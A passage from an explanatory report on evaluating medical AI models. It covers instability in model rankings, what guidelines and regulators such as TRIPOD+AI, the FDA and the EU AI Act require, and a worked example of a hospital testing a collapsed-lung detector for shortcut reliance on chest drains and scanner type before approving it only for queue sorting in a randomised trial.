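The ranking is also unstable. When Lotfian Delouee and colleagues rescored the models using independent studies, TabPFN v2 fell from first place to 12th in one medical example and 17th in the other, though it lost only 5 to 6% of its points. The two new leaders may rank first partly because they are recent models whose weaknesses few independent studies have examined yet. The researchers describe the scores as estimates that do not replace measurement. A hospital can use the interpretability score to check whether a model is credited with an explanation tool, but it still has to test whether the explanations are faithful and useful.

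### What guidelines and regulators ask for

None of the main guidelines or regulations requires an evaluator to test a model's representations:

| Document | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | A full report of how researchers developed and validated a prediction model | Reporting guideline |
| PROBAST+AI | A judgement of a study's quality, risk of bias and relevance to the intended patients | Assessment tool |
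| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Device description, performance validation, risk management, transparency and attention to bias | Non-binding draft, not yet final in October 2026 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Clinical evaluation, risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, data governance, record keeping, transparency and human oversight | From August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices |

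Ardic and Dinc (2026) note in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* that TRIPOD+AI covers external validation and calibration. Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI sets a minimum score for a model, so a well-reported study can still describe a model that performs poorly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much clinical software. Its guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), has been a draft since January 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the draft covers a product's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

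Some decision-support software does not count as a device and needs no FDA review. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption (Mondaq, *"Deregulation" On The Menu*, 2026). For other software, the FDA asks whether a clinician can understand the basis of a recommendation (Mondaq, *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, 2026). Of these rules, this one comes closest to addressing interpretability, but it concerns the information shown to the clinician, not the model's internal representation.

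In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested evaluating generative AI with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. The discussion paper sets no current requirements, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes the provisional deal reached in May, which set the 2028 date for medical devices and included a promise to reduce overlap with existing device law. The European Parliament adopted the amendment in June, and it entered into force in late July. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly provides more time.

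The delay may also exempt some products permanently. Soares (2026) pointed out before the vote, in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that systems already on the market when the new dates arrive do not have to comply unless their makers change them significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate, later deadline.

Bellibatlu reads the FDA's documents and the AI Act as requiring manufacturers to document their testing, but not as prescribing particular tests. A hospital that wants to know whether an encoder records which scanner produced an image, or whether a model relies on that information, therefore has to run those tests itself or ask for them in the purchase contract.

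### A worked file for one model

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Radiologists currently read every X-ray, after an average wait of 60 minutes. The hospital could use the model to move flagged X-rays to the front of the queue, or to clear unflagged X-rays without a radiologist.

It runs the model silently on 10,000 patients, with one X-ray each. Of these patients, 200 have a collapsed lung, and 120 of the 200 already have a chest drain. Before looking at the results, the hospital decides what will happen if the model does not pass each test:

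| Test | Requirement | Result (95% interval) | Verdict | If not passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Above 0.85 | 0.93 (0.91–0.95) | Pass | Reject |
| Specificity | Above 90% | 94.0% (93.5–94.5%) | Pass | Reject |
| Blurred images | Sensitivity falls by less than 5 points | 2 points (0–4) | Pass | Reject |
| Probe for portable scanner | AUROC below 0.60 | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) | Fail | Test each scanner type separately |
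| AUROC within each scanner type | Both above 0.85 | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) and 0.92 (0.89–0.95) | Pass | Reject |
| Chest drain painted out | Average risk falls by less than 0.05 more than after a control edit | 0.34 (0.30–0.38) | Fail | Measure untreated patients separately |
| Sensitivity in untreated women minus untreated men | Within 10 points either way | 3 points (−19 to 24) | Inconclusive | Collect more cases |

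The model failed the probe test, but this is not a reason to reject it, because it still ranks patients well within each scanner type. A rule that rejected the model for any failed test would reject it because of the probe alone.

The drain result is more serious. The model finds 114 of the 120 collapsed lungs with a drain (95%), but only 52 of the 80 without one (65%, with an interval of about 54 to 75%). The cases without a drain are more urgent, and the overall sensitivity of 83% doesn't show how many of them the model misses.

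The hospital should not let the model clear X-rays. If it did, no radiologist would look at the 9,246 X-rays the model left unflagged, and 28 of those show an untreated collapsed lung. Good results on the other tests cannot make up for those missed cases.

Sorting the queue is different, because a radiologist still reads every X-ray. The model flags 754 X-rays: 52 untreated collapsed lungs, 114 treated ones and 588 false positives. If radiologists read the flagged X-rays after 10 minutes and work at the same pace as before, the others wait about four minutes longer:

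extra wait = 754 × 50 / 9,246 = 4.1 minutes

The 52 untreated patients the model detects wait 50 minutes less, and the 28 it misses wait four minutes more. On average, untreated patients wait 31 minutes less, even though the model relies partly on drains.

The hospital therefore approves the model for sorting the queue, but only in a randomised trial. The model sorts the queue on randomly chosen days, and radiologists work as before on the others. The main outcome is the time until an untreated patient receives treatment, not the time until a radiologist reads the X-ray.

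The hospital also sets a maximum wait for unflagged X-rays and hides the model's negative results, because staff could mistake a missing flag for an all-clear. It keeps collecting cases to compare women with men. Estimating the difference to within 10 points would require about 175 untreated patients of each sex. The hospital asks the developer to retrain the model with more untreated cases, and will repeat the drain test on the new version.

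The approval covers only this way of working. If the hospital later decided to leave unflagged X-rays until the morning, patients the model missed could wait for hours, so the hospital would need to reconsider the approval.
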